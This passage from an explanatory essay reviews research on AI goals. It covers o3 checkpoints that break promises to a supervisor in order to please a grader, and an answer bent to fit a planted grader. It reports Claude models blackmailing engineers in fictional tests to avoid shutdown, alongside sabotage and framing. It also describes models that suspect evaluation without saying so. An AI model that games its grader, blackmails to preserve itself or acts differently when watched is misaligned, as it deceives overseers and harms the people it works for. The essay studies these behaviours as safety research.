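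They then applied the method to checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favored the grader more in their choices, while the differences in how much they favored other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

The clearest result came from a task in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish without that tool. This table shows how often the model broke its promise.

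| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise before reading any documents, and it did so about as often after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Telling the model that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior much more.

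### Why one goal can look like many

Someone who did not know the late checkpoint's beliefs about its grader might think the checkpoint had several different goals. The table shows what a model would do if its only goal were to please the grader.

| What it believes the grader rewards | What it does | Goal an observer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensions | Writes comprehensions | A liking for compact code |
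| For-loops | Writes for-loops | A liking for explicit code |
| Honesty | Keeps its promise | Honesty |
| Finishing the task | Breaks its promise | Finishing at any cost |

In another episode, a late checkpoint received a request for a random odd number, along with a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint answered 4, which would look like an arithmetic mistake without its written reasoning.

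The explanation has the same form as Stigler and Becker's. Approval is the commodity, a style of code is one of the goods that produce it, and a belief about the grader determines which good works best. But Stigler and Becker had no independent measure of euphoria or style, whereas Højmark and colleagues set the model's beliefs about the grader and could predict in which direction a model seeking the grader's approval would change its behavior. If the late checkpoint had broken its promise equally often in both conditions, the explanation would have failed.

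The two copies no longer have the same weights, so the comparison assumes that the documents changed only what the models believed. The documents described what the parties reward but left out how AI models respond, so that a copy could not simply imitate those responses. They still had some other effect, because both sets made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made it more salient. An effect that is equal in both copies does not change the gap between them, but the researchers could not rule out every difference between the two sets of documents.

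Siding with the grader became more common during training, so the results also count against stability over time if we treat successive checkpoints as one agent. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, since a model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

It is unclear how many other models behave this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study during a training course. It used Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and the effect did not appear. One small replication can't show whether Olmo's training never produced the tendency or the method failed to detect it, but it is a reason not to generalise from o3.

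Even for o3, "pleasing the grader" may describe several related goals. A model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to prevent developers from changing some other goal, and the study's definition deliberately covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. To distinguish between them, researchers could teach a model that the grader still scores its answers but that developers now delete the scores unread. A model that wants high scores for their own sake should keep trying to earn them, whereas one that wants to avoid modification would have no reason to.

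### Which strategies training spreads

AI developers can sometimes predict changes in behaviour better than economists can predict changes in taste, because they control the process that causes them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps to predict its behaviour afterwards, but the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically in between. The report predicts the change with an equation from population genetics:

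d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2*κηgπ*(1 − *π*).

Here *π* is the share of the model's attempts that show the behaviour, *L* is the logarithm of *π*/(1 − *π*), *g* is how many standard deviations better the behaviour scores than the alternatives, and *κη* is a constant for the training method. *L* grows about 25 times more slowly when one in a hundred attempts shows the behaviour than when half do, because *π*(1 − *π*) is about 0.01 instead of 0.25. The developers estimated *κη* from a single run and used it to predict gains for several different principles. It works like *k* in the habit rule for tea, except that they did not estimate it again for each prediction.

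A trait can also spread without causing the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports simulations in which the reward depended on the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany good actions also became more common, but a trait that no action displayed could not spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring these pressures and predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose 10,000 training attempts are divided evenly among environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward up to 1,000 times if there are 10 environments, but only 10 times if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. The essay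 *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

Training across varied environments gives some reason to expect that heavily trained models will have goals that persist across settings, but it doesn't show which goals. A model could do whatever the grader rewards or do what the developers intend, and both strategies work in every environment where the grader rewards what the developers intend. More variety favours both over narrow tricks. Developers can separate the two only by including cases where the grader rewards something they don't intend, but developers who know about such a case will usually correct the grader.

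### How far trained behaviour carries over

Anthropic has tested whether good behaviour learned in one setting appears in others. Its researchers had found that Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional episodes to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to remove this behaviour from older Claude models. They measured it by the average rate of misconduct in three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

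| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of these, about 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the best evidence that a trait carried over. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a person facing a dilemma asked for advice, then tested it in episodes in which it faced the dilemma itself and could act. This model also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as the rate was 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's published principles.

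Test results are less informative when a model has been trained on close copies of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Someone who saw only the blackmail results might have concluded that the model had a lasting aversion to harming people, when it had mostly learned how to behave in one kind of scenario.

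Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The weights were the same, so its good behaviour partly depended on the name used in the prompt. Experimental models trained further on documents about Claude's principles still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think.

In a smaller model, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. This was a fairly gentle test, because the later training pushed in the same direction. Lindsey, from the same company, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training often carries over poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The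 advice experiment shows that wide transfer is possible, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that developers can't yet rely on it.

### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly recognise that these experiments are tests. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

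Suppose such a model behaves well in every test and then badly in ordinary use. It may have one goal throughout, such as pleasing evaluators, and act on it only when it thinks they are watching. It may have a goal that the wording of the tests happens to bring out. Or ordinary use may contain temptations that the tests left out. The model's suspicion that it is being tested could explain the difference even if it is equally strong in every test, because it may be weaker in ordinary use.

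Good behaviour in both tests and real use would be easier to interpret if researchers knew that the model had not suspected a test during real use. They can't easily use tests to study how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. At a rate of 96 per cent, 1,000 test episodes would include only 40 in which the model did not raise the possibility of a test, and those 40 may differ in other ways, for example by offering less temptation. The model may also consider the possibility without believing it, so researchers can't tell from the 96 per cent rate how strongly it suspected a test or whether the suspicion affected what it did.

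A model that doesn't mention being tested may also still suspect that it is. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers found cases in which it believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers will probably have to rely more on such internal evidence.

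Teaching beliefs through documents avoids part of this problem, because the researchers compare two copies that face the same task. If both copies suspect a test equally, suspicion alone can't explain why one broke a promise 87 per cent of the time and the other 9 per cent. It could still affect how large that difference would be in ordinary use.

### Goals that predicted something new

In the most demanding test so far, the late o3 checkpoint tended to side with its grader both on trivial matters of coding style and on keeping a promise, as the researchers could predict before seeing the behaviour. This supports attributing one goal to that checkpoint across those tasks, but not to Olmo 3 or to the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. Sonnet 4 also showed the good conduct it had learned from giving advice in a setting unlike its training, but many goals would produce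 the same conduct, including a wish to do what evaluators approve of.

The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted have passed a weaker test by predicting most of the largest models' free answers. The ten-to-one exchange rate between American and Japanese lives has not passed even that test. Until somebody uses it to predict what a model does when lives are at stake in a task, it only summarises how GPT-4o answered one kind of question. Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect record on blackmail likewise summarises its behaviour in episodes like those it trained on, and that record has already proved a poor predictor of its behaviour elsewhere.
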